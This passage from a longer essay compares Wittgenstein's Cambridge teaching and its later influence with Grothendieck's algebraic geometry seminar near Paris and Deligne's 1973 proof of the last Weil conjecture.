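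Wittgenstein was born in Vienna in 1889 and studied logic with Bertrand Russell at Cambridge before the First World War. He thought his first book, the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), had solved the main problems of philosophy, and he gave up the subject for most of the 1920s. After his return to Cambridge in 1929, he came to believe that such problems arise when people misunderstand how ordinary words work. He published almost none of this later philosophy before he died in 1951. Until his *Philosophical Investigations* came out in 1953, people could learn it only from his classes, conversation or copied notes.

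### The room in Whewell's Court

In *The Wittgenstein Lectures, Revisited*, Klagge (2019) collected students' memories of Wittgenstein's classes. The first took place on 20 January 1930 in an ordinary lecture room. About fifteen people attended the classes that term, including G. E. Moore, then the professor of philosophy. Wittgenstein later taught mostly in his own sparsely furnished rooms at the top of a staircase in Whewell's Court, part of Trinity College. A few early arrivals got deck chairs and the others sat on the floor. The room held twelve people comfortably, but 31 came to the first class of 1947 and ten to the last.

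The class usually met twice a week for about two hours. Wittgenstein spoke without notes, walked about, wrote on a blackboard and often got stuck. Wasfi Hijab, a student in the last two years, estimated that silence took up fifteen to twenty minutes of a class. Wittgenstein cursed himself during these pauses or called himself a fool. His American pupil Norman Malcolm reported that he could improvise only because he had already thought and written a great deal about each problem. The logician Georg Kreisel noticed that Wittgenstein could sketch the next day's class in a few minutes on a Friday walk, and thought the sketch expressed his ideas much better than the class did. In 1937 Wittgenstein confessed in a letter that he had often pretended to his audience that a matter was clear to him when he only hoped it would become so.

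One class in 1931 shows how Wittgenstein worked. He asked the students to imagine a rope that ran out of the window and across the college court. Someone measuring it foot by foot would never reach the end. They could say that the rope was longer than any length one cared to name, but no measurement would show that it was infinitely long. Wittgenstein then imagined a machine with a pointer that turns through an angle whose tangent is proportional to the rope's length. He suggested that if the pointer turned through ninety degrees, we would call the rope infinitely long. The second method of measuring gave the words "infinitely long" a use that they did not have with the first.

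Wittgenstein was distressed when thirty or forty people came to his class for mathematicians in the autumn of 1933, and after a few weeks he told them he could not go on. He dictated to a small group instead, including Alice Ambrose and Francis Skinner, and had copies made for the others. The copies had blue paper covers, so people called the text the Blue Book. Copies soon reached people he had not meant to have them. Two of his best-known ideas took shape in the Blue Book. A language game is a simple activity in which words have a use, such as giving and obeying orders. A family resemblance is the overlapping likeness among things that share a name, such as games, but have no single feature in common.

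Wittgenstein controlled who could attend. In 1938 he taught a group he had chosen himself, and in 1939 he refused to let the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright join in the middle of a term. Twardowski had required a year of written summaries before he admitted students to his seminar, but Wittgenstein mainly required them to stay for the whole term. He told Hijab that he was like a piano teacher, who teaches a technique, and that a visitor who heard only a little would hear discordant notes. This defence is reasonable, but the rule also meant that nobody could judge the teaching without first spending a term under its influence.

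Wittgenstein was impatient with people who arrived with philosophical views of their own. He had the Moral Sciences Club, the university's philosophical society, routinely invite speakers to open with "some philosophical puzzle". Karl Popper began his talk there in October 1946 by objecting that the wording of the invitation was biased, because it implied that philosophy has no genuine problems. The minutes record an unusually controversial meeting, and Wittgenstein called Popper "an ass" in a letter to a friend.

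Wittgenstein also urged several pupils to leave academic philosophy. Maurice Drury became a psychiatrist and Skinner a factory mechanic, while Malcolm ignored the advice. Wittgenstein tried to leave too, travelling to the Soviet Union in 1935 to look for work as a labourer, but he received only offers to teach philosophy. He became professor in 1939, called the job "a kind of living death" in 1945, and resigned in 1947.

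### What five pupils did with the teaching

Elizabeth Anscombe came to the classes during the war, troubled by phenomenalism, the view that talk about physical objects is really talk about our sensations. She could not believe it, but she could not find her way out of it either. In a class in 1944 she blurted out that she still wanted to say "Blue is there". The older students laughed, but Wittgenstein took her seriously and wondered aloud what medicine she needed. He asked her to suppose that we had a word "painy" for a property of certain surfaces, presumably ones that hurt whoever touches them. We could learn to use such a word, but nobody would think that it meant a pain in the surface. Anscombe recalled that the medicine worked. She later translated the *Investigations* and wrote *Intention* (1957), a study of what it is to act for a reason.

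Rush Rhees attended a few of Wittgenstein's classes in 1933, found them confusing and decided not to go back. He returned in 1935 and became one of Wittgenstein's closest friends. He taught at Swansea and spent much of his life editing Wittgenstein's papers, a responsibility he shared with Anscombe and von Wright.

Malcolm brought Wittgenstein's teaching to Cornell University. His book *Dreaming* (1959) developed an idea from a 1939 class, that our concept of a dream is based on what people report when they wake. Von Wright worked further from Wittgenstein's teaching. He pioneered the logic of obligation and permission, a formal subject unlike anything in the classes, but later defended Wittgenstein's view that explaining an action by its reasons differs from explaining an event by its causes. John Wisdom, who already taught at Cambridge, compared philosophical discussion to psychoanalysis.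 In 1935 he told the Moral Sciences Club that people might accuse Wittgenstein of saying nothing definite, but that his lectures changed those who heard them.

Von Wright, Wisdom and Anscombe each later held Wittgenstein's chair at Cambridge. They shared few theses in their books, but they had a common habit of asking, when a problem looked deep, how people use the words in it and how a child would learn them.

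### The diary and the sign "S"

The school's central argument concerned a private language. Wittgenstein meant a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so that nobody else could understand it. A code would not qualify, because someone else could break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that the idea matters because Descartes and many later philosophers thought a person could be certain of his own experiences while doubting whether anything else existed. He would then need a way to identify those experiences without relying on other people or the physical world.

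Wittgenstein imagines someone who wants to keep a diary of a recurring sensation. On Monday the diarist has the sensation, concentrates on it and writes "S". He cannot define the sign in words, because other people could then learn it. On Thursday he writes "S" again. Wittgenstein asks what would make this second entry correct.

If "S" means the sensation he is having on Thursday, the entry cannot be false, because that sensation is both what the sign means and what the entry reports. Wittgenstein remarks that "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct", and concludes that we cannot speak of correctness here.

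The other answer is that "S" means the sensation he named on Monday. For this to work, he must have given the sign a definite use on Monday, but all he did then was attend to a feeling and make a mark. Suppose Thursday's feeling is a little fainter. Whether it still counts as S depends on what kind of thing the sign was meant to name, and attending to Monday's feeling did not settle that. The diarist may say he remembers how he meant it, but remembering cannot create a rule that never existed. Wittgenstein compares him to a man who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

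The diarist could avoid this problem by tying the sign to something public. Suppose he finds that whenever he writes "S", an instrument shows that his blood pressure has risen. He can use the sign to predict a reading, and the prediction can be wrong. But other people can learn this use too. The sign means something like "the feeling I get when my blood pressure rises", and it would make no difference if the feeling had changed from one occasion to the next without his noticing.

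### Disagreement over what the argument proves

Many early readers learned the private language argument from Malcolm's 1954 review of the *Investigations*, and critics of Wittgenstein often refuted Malcolm's version instead. They usually took the problem to be that the diarist could never check whether his memory was deceiving him. On that reading, the argument would also rule out public language, because speakers of English rely on memory too. Anthony Kenny pointed out that the diary passage is about remembering what "S" means, not about recognising the sensation without mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and holds that memory is irrelevant, because the diarist never gave the sign a meaning that he could remember or forget.

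The pupils and their successors also disagreed about whether language needs a community. In 1954 Rhees argued against A. J. Ayer, who thought that a Robinson Crusoe alone since birth could invent words for the things on his island. Malcolm later took much the same position as Rhees, against Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, commentators on the *Investigations*. Wittgenstein's manuscripts contain support for both views. One proposed compromise compares language to chess, which is essentially a game for two although a person can play it alone.

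In 1982, Saul Kripke turned the debate about private language to the question of what makes it true that a person means one thing rather than another. His example was someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. All this person's past answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule that agrees with addition below 57 and otherwise always gives 5. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein thought that no fact about the person makes it true that he meant addition, and that we say someone means addition when a community accepts the way he calculates. A private language is then impossible from the start. The problem is ingenious, but the reading is doubtful because it gives Wittgenstein's diary example no role in the argument, and because Wittgenstein himself attributed the paradox to a misunderstanding.

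Others doubt that Wittgenstein was trying to prove a private language impossible. They think he let his opponent try to explain what such a language would be until the opponent ran out of things to say. Hymers (2025), in *Wittgenstein on Private Language, Sensation and Perception*, denies that the passages attempt a refutation or aim to show that language is intrinsically social.

The diary example defeats the idea that concentrating on a feeling is enough to give a word meaning. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a speaker needs other people, since Ayer's Crusoe could check his word for a kind of bird against the next bird he saw. People who had attended Wittgenstein's classes for years could not settle what he meant here, whereas Suslin's counterexample had settled the question about Borel sets at once.

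### Ryle, Gellner and the replies

Gilbert Ryle, the most influential philosopher in Oxford after the war, knew Wittgenstein and admired his work. In a 1951 essay quoted by Murphy (2025), Ryle complained that philosophers who had never met Wittgenstein "can be heard talking philosophy in his tones of voice", and that students who could barely spell his name wrinkled their noses at whatever had a bad smell for him. Wittgenstein had written in 1931 that a philosophy teacher gives his pupils food in order to change their taste. The students Ryle described had evidently acquired Wittgenstein's taste without learning his arguments. Wittgenstein had feared something similar, and ended a course in 1939 by saying that the seed he was most likely to sow was "a certain jargon".

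Ernest Gellner, who taught at the London School of Economics, made a much harsher attack in *Words and Things* (1959). He treated Wittgenstein, Ryle and the Oxford philosophers as one movement, "linguistic philosophy", resting on four errors. According to Gellner, these philosophers inferred that a thing exists because people use the word for it successfully, and treated common usage as a standard of how one ought to speak. He said they also held that a word has meaning only if there is something it does not apply to, and that language is too varied for any general theory. He concluded that the movement protected accepted opinion from criticism and hid its own doctrines by evasion.

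Gilbert Ryle, the editor of *Mind*, returned the review copy of Ernest Gellner's *Words and Things* (1959), an attack on Wittgenstein and linguistic philosophy, saying that its abusiveness disqualified it as a contribution to an academic subject. Bertrand Russell, who had written the book's introduction, protested in *The Times*. Nineteen people joined the correspondence, according to Uschanov's *The Strange Death of Ordinary Language Philosophy* (2001).

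Most philosophers who reviewed Gellner's book disliked it. Dummett (1960), in *Oxford Philosophy*, replied that Gellner had invented his target. Wittgenstein despised the Oxford philosophers, and his close followers were mostly hostile to the cult of ordinary language there. The Oxford group wanted exact descriptions of everyday usage, while Wittgenstein asked what part a way of speaking plays in people's lives. Gellner had warned readers that members of the movement would deny sharing a doctrine, so anyone who said he had never held the view seemed to confirm the charge, much as Luzin's generosity had counted against him in Moscow.

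Dummett also defended particular arguments. Anscombe once said it was natural for people to have believed that the sun circled the earth, since that is how things look. Wittgenstein asked her how it would have looked if it had looked as though the earth were turning. His question does not depend on a general theory of meaning, so Gellner could not answer it by refuting one. Uschanov, who openly defends the school, checked another of Gellner's charges. Gellner called the argument from successful usage essential to the movement and used free will as his example, but neither Wittgenstein nor Ryle used that argument in their lectures on free will.

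These replies deal well with the doctrines Gellner described, but they do less to answer the complaint about discipleship, which Ryle himself had made. Dummett also conceded that Wittgenstein's remarks on the nature of philosophy were probably the weakest part of his work. Wittgenstein said philosophy should put forward no theses, but Dummett found it quite easy to list theses Wittgenstein had put forward.

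### American dissertations, 1981–2010

By the end of the twentieth century, most historians agreed that Wittgenstein's influence on analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities, had declined. Bonino and Tripodi (2019) tried to measure this in *Academic Success in America*. Among 21,014 American doctoral dissertations in philosophy from 1981 to 2010, they found 329, written in philosophy programmes, whose abstracts mention Wittgenstein. They compared these with 404 that mention at least one of four leading analytic philosophers: David Lewis, Saul Kripke, Jerry Fodor and Michael Dummett.

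They then looked up each author's later career and scored the highest post reached. A full professor in a top-ranked department counted 65, an assistant professor there 50, and someone with no academic job 0. They adjusted the scores for recent graduates, who had had less time to rise. Their earlier conference poster, *Distant Reading in the History of Philosophy*, gives the averages:

| Philosopher named in the abstract | Dissertations | Average career score |
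|---|---|---|
| Wittgenstein | 329 | 35.70 |
| Hans-Georg Gadamer | 102 | 37.26 |
| Random sample of all dissertations | 200 | 42.67 |
| Spinoza | 115 | 43.42 |
| Lewis, Kripke, Fodor or Dummett | 404 | 48.15 |

Of the Wittgenstein group, 115 people (35%) never obtained a post as a professor of philosophy, compared with 68 (17%) of the analytic group.

The analytic group had studied at better universities on average, which explains part of the difference. But at universities of the same rank, the Wittgenstein group still scored eight to twelve points lower. Bonino and Tripodi also considered whether there were too many Wittgenstein specialists, but found that specialists in Heidegger, an even more popular subject, had better careers. They have no independent measure of the candidates' ability, so their conclusion that the topic itself affected careers is plausible but unproven. The random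 sample is probably the fairest comparison, because the four analytic philosophers were chosen for their standing in the tradition that was hiring. Using that sample reduces the gap from about twelve points to seven.

Many of these 329 people were not disciples of anyone, and some only mentioned Wittgenstein in passing. The figures therefore reflect his standing among employers rather than how his pupils fared. Students remained interested in him. Throughout the three decades, he was the twentieth-century philosopher they mentioned most often after Heidegger, although the share of abstracts mentioning him fell from 2.79% in the 1980s to 1.2% in the 2000s.

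### Why the school lost ground

One explanation is that Wittgenstein's method left students without problems to build on. If a puzzle disappears once someone properly describes how a word is used, the next student has nothing to extend. Bernard Williams recalled people saying, when he was a young philosopher in Oxford, that all of philosophy would be over in fifty years. Anscombe once heard someone ask Wittgenstein what his teaching came to, and he did not answer. In 1940 he wondered whether he was the kind of teacher who raises pupils to an unnatural height, from which they sink as soon as he leaves the room.

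The vocabulary of the dissertations fits this explanation. Words such as "theory", "problem", "argument" and "solution" make up 15.3% of the terms in the analytic abstracts and 7.3% in the Wittgensteinian ones, which use the word "philosophy" more than three times as often. But the explanation fits earlier decades less well. In a smaller and less reliable sample from 1951 to 1980, people who wrote on Wittgenstein did no worse than others, and in the 1960s they did much better than average, even though the method was the same. Philosophers also worked on the private language argument for decades, though much of that work was about how to read Wittgenstein.

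A change of philosophical fashion fits the dates better. After the war the centre of analytic philosophy moved to the United States, where Willard Van Orman Quine denied that questions of meaning can be sharply separated from questions of fact. Wittgenstein's separation of philosophy from science depends on that distinction. In 1963 Donald Davidson argued that reasons for action are causes after all. Fodor then treated thinking as a kind of computation, and in the 1970s Kripke and Lewis revived metaphysics. Young philosophers who accepted even half of these views had little use for Wittgenstein's method.

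Philosophers may also have lost the confidence to defend a subject that is not a science. Uschanov blames Gellner above all, because later critics repeated his caricature of the works instead of reading them. In 1961 the comedy revue *Beyond the Fringe* also made fun of Oxford philosophers. Ridicule may have mattered in Britain, but there are no reliable figures for that country. It cannot be the main cause in America, where Wittgensteinians had their best decade just after Gellner's book appeared. Tripodi (2020), in *Analytic philosophy and the later Wittgensteinian tradition*, points instead to the economic crisis of the 1970s, which made posts scarce and turned the dispute over method into a fight for jobs.

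Bonino and Tripodi found that careers worsened before students turned to other subjects. They suggest that the decline began with the relatively few people who controlled hiring. Wittgenstein's pupils held his Cambridge chair for most of the years from 1948 to 1986. In America, however, some influential philosophers admired him, but the only close group of followers was Malcolm's at Cornell, which was rather isolated.

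## Alexander Grothendieck's seminar near Paris, 1960–1970

Unlike Wittgenstein, who left his pupils a method but few problems to build on, Alexander Grothendieck gave his pupils more problems than they could finish. In the 1960s he ran a weekly seminar near Paris. He had a complete plan for rebuilding algebraic geometry and using it to prove André Weil's conjectures about counting the solutions of equations, and he divided the work among his pupils. He left in 1970, and three years later one of his pupils, Pierre Deligne, proved the last of the conjectures by a route Grothendieck had not planned.

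Grothendieck was born in Germany in 1928. His father, a Russian anarchist, died in Auschwitz. Grothendieck made his name in functional analysis and turned to algebraic geometry in about 1955, after Weil and Zariski had replaced the Italian school's foundations for the subject. In 1959 he and Jean Dieudonné became the first two professors at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHÉS), a private institute that the businessman Léon Motchane had founded the year before. Dieudonné turned Grothendieck's drafts into *Éléments de géométrie algébrique*, a treatise of 1,800 pages.

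### Counting points modulo 5

Arithmetic modulo 5 uses only the numbers 0 to 4, because it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5. In this arithmetic, the equation y² = x³ + x + 1 has eight solutions. When x = 0, the right side is 1, so y can be 1 or 4. Setting x to 2, 3 or 4 also gives two solutions each, but x = 1 gives none, because the right side is 3 and no square leaves the remainder 3. Geometers add one point at infinity, for a total of nine points.

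A straight line has 5 + 1 = 6 points modulo 5, so the curve's number of points differs from a line's by 3. In the 1930s Helmut Hasse proved that for curves of this kind modulo a prime p, the difference is at most 2√p, which is about 4.47 when p is 5.

The single count of 9 also determines how many points the curve has over larger number systems. Adding a square root of 2 to the five numbers, much as the complex numbers add a square root of −1, gives a system of 25 numbers a + b√2. Others have 125 numbers, 625 and so on. Over the system with 5ⁿ numbers, the curve has

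Nₙ = 5ⁿ + 1 − αⁿ − βⁿ

points, where α and β are the two complex numbers with sum −3 and product 5. For n = 1 the formula gives 5 + 1 + 3 = 9. For n = 2, α² + β² = (−3)² − 2·5 = −1, so there are 27 points. Both α and β have absolute value √5, so their sum cannot be larger than 2√5, which is Hasse's bound.

In 1949 Weil conjectured that the same pattern holds for smooth shapes of every dimension d, over any number system with q elements, provided one includes the points at infinity. The count is always found by adding and subtracting powers of certain fixed numbers, which in the example are 5, 1, α and β. These numbers form pairs whose product is qᵈ, such as 5 and 1, or α and β. The last conjecture, that each number has absolute value √(qⁱ) for some whole number i from 0 to 2d, turned out to be by far the hardest to prove.

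Weil also predicted that the complex version of the shape determines how many of the numbers have each size. In the example, the complex points form the surface of a ring, which has two independent loops, corresponding to the two numbers of size √5. So a count of solutions in a finite number system contains information about the holes in a continuous surface.

### Neighbourhoods without nearness

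A number x in one of the larger systems is one of the original five exactly when x⁵ = x. The 9 points are therefore the points fixed by the map F (for Frobenius), which raises both coordinates to the fifth power.

Solomon Lefschetz, the critic of Moore's school, had already given topologists a way to count fixed points. They assign a shape one cohomology group for each dimension, and these groups record its holes. A map of the shape to itself acts on each group, and each action has a number called its trace. Alternately adding and subtracting the traces, starting from dimension 0, gives the number of fixed points. For example, reflecting a circle in a line through its centre has trace 1 in dimension 0 and −1 in dimension 1, because it reverses the direction around the circle. The formula gives 1 − (−1) = 2, which matches the two points where the line meets the circle. For the curve modulo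 5, the traces of F ought to be 1, −3 and 5, which would give 1 − (−3) + 5 = 9 fixed points.

But cohomology relied on a notion of nearness, and the numbers modulo 5 have no useful one. Algebraic geometers had only a coarse substitute, in which a neighbourhood of a point on a line is the whole line with finitely many other points removed. Such neighbourhoods are too big. For example, one can choose a continuously varying square root of x on a small disc of complex numbers that avoids 0, but not on any algebraic neighbourhood.

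Grothendieck solved the problem by using coverings as if they were small neighbourhoods. For example, the map x = z² covers the line without 0 twice, and x has a square root, z, on the covering. He called such coverings étale and used them to build étale cohomology with the American mathematician Michael Artin. He also replaced the geometers' shapes with schemes. A scheme can combine an equation's complex version with its versions modulo 5, modulo 7 and so on, which lets mathematicians carry information from one number system to another.

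By 1964 Grothendieck could prove Weil's conjectures that the zeta function of a variety over a finite field is rational and satisfies a functional equation, as Jackson recounts in *Comme Appelé du Néant*. Bernard Dwork, who did not belong to the school, had proved rationality in 1959 by quite different methods. Weil's conjecture about the absolute values of the function's zeros and poles was still open.

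### Tuesdays at a quarter past two

Luc Illusie, who joined the seminar in 1964, described it to younger mathematicians in Chicago in 2007, in a conversation published as *Reminiscences of Grothendieck and His School*, by Illusie, Beilinson and colleagues. The seminar met on Tuesdays at 2:15 for an hour and a half, with tea afterward. Grothendieck gave most of the talks. Over the summer he prepared rough "pre-notes", which he gave to the other speakers. He asked students to write up the talks.

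Illusie had trained in analysis and topology and knew no algebraic geometry, but Grothendieck told him to write up the first talks of the coming year. Illusie handed in about fifty pages, which Grothendieck considered a reasonable length. When Christian Houzel once offered Grothendieck ten pages, Grothendieck told him, "When you have written fifty pages, then come back."

Illusie also gave Grothendieck a paper of his own, which he thought was finished. Grothendieck returned it covered in pencil marks, on everything from the mathematics to the French. They went through such drafts at Grothendieck's house from two in the afternoon, with breaks for a walk and dinner, until Illusie caught the last train to Paris. Twardowski had corrected his students' work just as strictly, but they were summarizing other people's books as an exercise, while Grothendieck's students were writing the standard reference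 works of a new subject.

The seminar's published volumes, known as SGA, run to more than 5,000 pages. These are the later ones:

| Volume | Seminar | Main subject | Led with | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA 4 | 1963–64 | Étale cohomology | Michael Artin, Jean-Louis Verdier | 1972–73 |
| SGA 5 | 1964–66 | Trace formulas for counting points | – | 1977 |
| SGA 6 | 1966–67 | The Riemann–Roch theorem | Pierre Berthelot, Illusie | 1971 |
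| SGA 7 | 1967–69 | How cohomology changes within a family of shapes | Deligne, Nicholas Katz | 1972–73 |

Writing up the talks also exposed mistakes. During SGA 5, Grothendieck claimed at the board that if a map acts on an object made of two parts, its trace on the whole is the sum of its traces on the parts. Nobody in the audience saw a problem. He later asked Daniel Ferrand to write up a related construction. Ferrand got stuck, went back to the simpler claim about traces, and found a counterexample. Deligne then repaired the theory with a stricter definition, and Illusie developed the repair in his thesis. The Italians had accepted two faulty proofs of the completeness theorem for more than fifteen years, whereas Grothendieck's seminar used exact definitions and assigned a student to check every line.

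Grothendieck was less reliable at choosing thesis topics. He asked Illusie to generalise a formula for the cohomology of products, but the tools did not exist yet. In late 1967 he suggested a new topic, on how shapes can be deformed, and Illusie finished most of the work in two years. He gave Lucile Bégueri-Poitou a thankless topic, and she stopped working with him. Michel Raynaud probably disliked his topic and found another by himself, which impressed Grothendieck. John Coates agreed to write up some lectures but gave up when his draft came back covered in corrections. In a conversation with Illusie, the mathematician Vladimir Drinfeld said that topics like these were bad for most students, and Illusie agreed that they had suited Grothendieck better.

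Katz came as a young postdoctoral researcher in 1968 and was amazed at how well Grothendieck matched problems to people. Visitors like Katz had already finished their theses, though, so they could risk working on a problem that led nowhere. Illusie could take that risk too, because a French state research post paid him during the seven years he spent on his doctorate.

### The plan for the last conjecture

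For the curve modulo 5, the conjecture about size has a short proof. One can add two points of the curve by drawing the line through them, which meets the curve at a third point, and reflecting that point in the x-axis. For any whole numbers m and n, there is then a map that sends each point P to mP + nF(P). The degree of this map, roughly the number of points that it sends to a typical point, works out as

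m² − 3mn + 5n².

With m = 1 and n = −1 the degree is 9, because P − F(P) is zero exactly when F leaves P fixed.

Suppose some curve of this kind had 11 points, 5 more than a line has. The degree would be m² − 5mn + 5n², which is −1 for m = 2 and n = 1. But a degree cannot be negative, so no such curve has 11 points. The same argument rules out every difference larger than 2√5.

Grothendieck wanted an argument like this for every dimension. In the mid-1960s he formulated the "standard conjectures", which Enrico Bombieri also found independently. They concern algebraic cycles, which are combinations of smaller shapes inside a given one, such as curves on a surface. Some of the conjectures state that there are enough cycles to produce certain operations on cohomology. Another states that certain numbers obtained by intersecting cycles always have the expected sign, just as the degree is never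 negative. Together they would imply the conjecture about size. Illusie writes in *Pierre Deligne et la géométrie arithmétique* that Grothendieck expected that conjecture to fall like a ripe fruit.

The standard conjectures were also meant to support a larger theory. By then geometers had several cohomology theories, which gave matching answers for no obvious reason. In the Bhāvanā interview *Growing up with Bourbaki*, Deligne compares them to one story in several languages. Grothendieck proposed that every shape has a "motive", from which all its cohomology groups come. But to construct motives as he intended, he needed to know that enough algebraic cycles exist. Deligne believes that Grothendieck tried very hard to construct them and failed.

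### Why Grothendieck left

In late 1969 the professors at the IHÉS learned that part of its money, never more than about 5 percent, came from the French military. They insisted that Motchane stop accepting it, and he agreed. A few months later, when the budget was tight, he took a grant from the minister of the army. Grothendieck tried to persuade the other professors to resign with him. None did, not even Deligne, whom the institute had hired mainly on his recommendation. Grothendieck's letter of resignation is dated 25 May 1970.

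Grothendieck probably had other reasons for leaving the institute besides its military funding. He had worked on the foundations of geometry for about twelve hours a day for ten years, and his colleague David Ruelle thought he had reached the ground floor of a building that needed ten more floors. In 1967 he had visited North Vietnam during the bombing. Illusie noticed Grothendieck beginning to lose interest in mathematics after the student revolt of May 1968. In July 1970 Grothendieck founded a group called Survival to campaign against war and environmental destruction, and he told an audience at Orsay that mathematical research was harmful.

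Cartier (2015), in *Alexander Grothendieck*, rejects the gossip that Grothendieck set out to destroy his own school. An article in the EMS Newsletter (2019) calls it completely false that he turned his back on mathematicians in 1970. He taught a course on geometry in Paris the following winter, and from 1973 he had doctoral students at the University of Montpellier. But he no longer led anyone through the programme. Only one person attended a seminar he gave at Montpellier in 1980–81.

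### Deligne's proof, 1973

Deligne came to Paris from Brussels at about the age of twenty. In his Abel Prize speech, *The Abel Prize and Curiosity-Driven Research*, he says that Grothendieck "did not mind my ignorance" and taught him his trade by having him write up two talks for SGA 4. Deligne also attended Jean-Pierre Serre's lectures at the Collège de France. Serre was a close friend of Grothendieck's and came to the seminar. He knew far more classical mathematics than Grothendieck and interested Deligne in modular forms, which are functions with so much symmetry that their coefficients can often be used to answer questions about whole numbers.

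For the best-known example, one multiplies out the product

x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴… = x − 24x² + 252x³ − 1472x⁴ + …

and writes τ(n) for the coefficient of xⁿ. In 1916 Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime p, τ(p) lies between −2√(p¹¹) and 2√(p¹¹). For p = 2 the bound is about 90.5, and τ(2) is −24. The bound looks like Hasse's 2√p, and Deligne showed in the late 1960s that it would follow from Weil's conjecture about size.

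On Serre's advice, Deligne read a paper in which the British mathematician Robert Rankin had proved a weaker form of Ramanujan's bound. Rankin had studied sums of the squares τ(n)² rather than of τ(n) itself. Because squares are never negative, they cannot cancel, so a limit on their sum is also a limit on each term.

Deligne realised that he could do something similar in geometry. He cut a shape into a family of slices, using a technique that Katz had presented in the seminar, and replaced Rankin's squares with higher even powers. Grothendieck's cohomology gave him the limit on the total. For a shape of dimension d, the difficult numbers α are the ones that should have absolute value √(qᵈ), since the others come from shapes of lower dimension. If r = |α|²/qᵈ, the conjecture is that r = 1. Deligne first proved only that r is at most q.

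He lowered the bound on r from q to 1 by applying this result to other shapes. Lists of k points of the original shape are the points of a new shape of dimension kd. One of the new shape's numbers is αᵏ, so rᵏ is also at most q. This holds for every k, and the powers of any number larger than 1 eventually exceed q, so r is at most 1. The number paired with α is qᵈ/α, and its ratio, 1/r, must also be at most 1, so r is exactly 1.

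Deligne proved the last of the Weil conjectures within two or three months of having the idea. He told Illusie in June 1973 and explained the proof the next month in six hours of lectures at Cambridge. Many people checked parts of it at a seminar afterwards, although Deligne does not think any one person checked everything. The proof appeared in 1974. It relied on trace formulas from Grothendieck's seminar SGA 5 that nobody had properly written up since Grothendieck left, and Milne recalls in *Grothendieck and Me* that some mathematicians thought Deligne should not get the Fields Medal for this reason. Illusie did the thankless work of writing them up, and the volume came out in 1977.

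### A school's taste

Katz and William Messing, whose thesis Grothendieck had informally supervised, explained the proof to him in July 1973. Grothendieck was excited but also disappointed that the standard conjectures were still unproved. Deligne says more bluntly that "since the proof used a trick, he did not care."

In 1957 Grothendieck proved a far-reaching version of the Riemann–Roch theorem, but left it to Jean-Pierre Serre and Armand Borel to publish. Borel suspected that Grothendieck was unhappy with a trick in the proof. Grothendieck thought a mathematician should develop the surrounding theory until a theorem is almost obvious. He compared this to soaking a nut until it opens by itself, instead of using a hammer and chisel. He hardly ever used examples. When someone in a discussion asked him for a specific prime number, he is supposed to have suggested 57, which is not prime because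 it equals 3 × 19.

This taste produced étale cohomology, and Deligne could not have written his proof without it. But it also led the school to overlook modular forms, which he needed too. Illusie finds it strange that the seminar ignored automorphic forms, which include modular forms, even though the subject made great progress in the 1960s. John Tate, another regular visitor, called classical mathematics of this kind Grothendieck's blind spot.

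Deligne had learned the school's methods and liked its style, but he disagreed with Grothendieck about what to work on next. He saw no tools for proving the standard conjectures, so he did not work on them, and he thinks this helped him. Serre, his second teacher, pointed him to Rankin's work. Without that, Deligne might still have been stuck, even with the same knowledge of cohomology.

Grothendieck may still have been right about what matters. He cared about the Weil conjectures as a sign of some deeper structure, and Deligne's proof left that structure unexplained. His taste seems to have done more harm among followers with less judgment of their own. Miles Reid, who studied partly under Deligne, complained in a 1988 textbook that a generation of mainly French students had come to think a problem worthless unless they could dress it up in abstract formalism.

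### "Récoltes et Semailles" and the replies

Between 1983 and 1986 Grothendieck wrote *Récoltes et Semailles* ("Reaping and Sowing"), a memoir of more than 1,900 pages. About two hundred copies went to colleagues. In its longest part, "The Burial", he accuses his former pupils, above all Deligne and Verdier, of taking some of his ideas without credit and letting the rest be forgotten. He lists six "construction sites" he thinks they should have continued. He also criticises his own conceit in the 1960s.

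Serre replied to *Récoltes et Semailles* in February 1986, writing that Grothendieck had not asked why he himself had abandoned the work, which every reader would ask. Verdier saw no basis for a discussion. Illusie tried to discuss the book with Grothendieck and settled some factual points, but Grothendieck remained convinced that everyone was against him. Illusie calls the idea that Grothendieck's work was buried ridiculous, because everyone in the field uses his language and theorems. Grothendieck also accuses Milne, who was never his pupil, of taking part in a fraud. Milne lists at least four accounts of motives that had appeared by 1970, all of which credit Grothendieck.

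Grothendieck later admitted that the book's account of one dispute was wrong. He had claimed that mathematicians were hiding the achievement of Zoghman Mebkhout, who worked on a theorem that translates certain differential equations into topology. Schapira (2022), in *A Truncated Manuscript*, replies that Masaki Kashiwara stated the theorem in 1975 and proved it in 1980. Schapira is not neutral, since he supervised Mebkhout's early work and wrote a book with Kashiwara. But after exchanging letters with Schapira and Houzel, Grothendieck himself wrote in May 1986 that Mebkhout's version mixed the true with the "downright false". The 2022 French edition omits these corrections.

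Some of the complaints were fair. Schapira agrees that "Verdier duality" should carry Grothendieck's name, and that Deligne perhaps did too little to stress that Grothendieck had invented motives. SGA 5 was not published for eleven years, and Verdier's thesis, on a technique the whole school used, came out only in 1996, after his death. But these delays seem more likely to have come from Grothendieck's sudden departure than from a plot. He had carelessly given away many of his papers in 1970, and Verdier had become busy with other subjects.

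### What mathematicians kept

Algebraic geometers now learn schemes and étale cohomology as part of their ordinary training, and many do not realise that the subject was ever different. Other parts of the programme were less widely used. The chapters on toposes, Grothendieck's very general notion of space, grew from 112 pages in the first typed notes of SGA 4 to 512 in the printed version. Milne and many others ignored these chapters because they could do étale cohomology without them, though toposes were more popular with logicians.

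Grothendieck thought that Deligne had buried motives until 1982, but Milne remembers them being everywhere in the 1970s. Both were partly right, since Deligne constantly used motives as a guide to what ought to be true, but hardly anyone worked on constructing them because that seemed to require the standard conjectures. In the mid-1980s Deligne described a special class of motives, the mixed Tate motives, and about fifteen years later mathematicians could use work by Vladimir Voevodsky to construct these without any unproved assumption.

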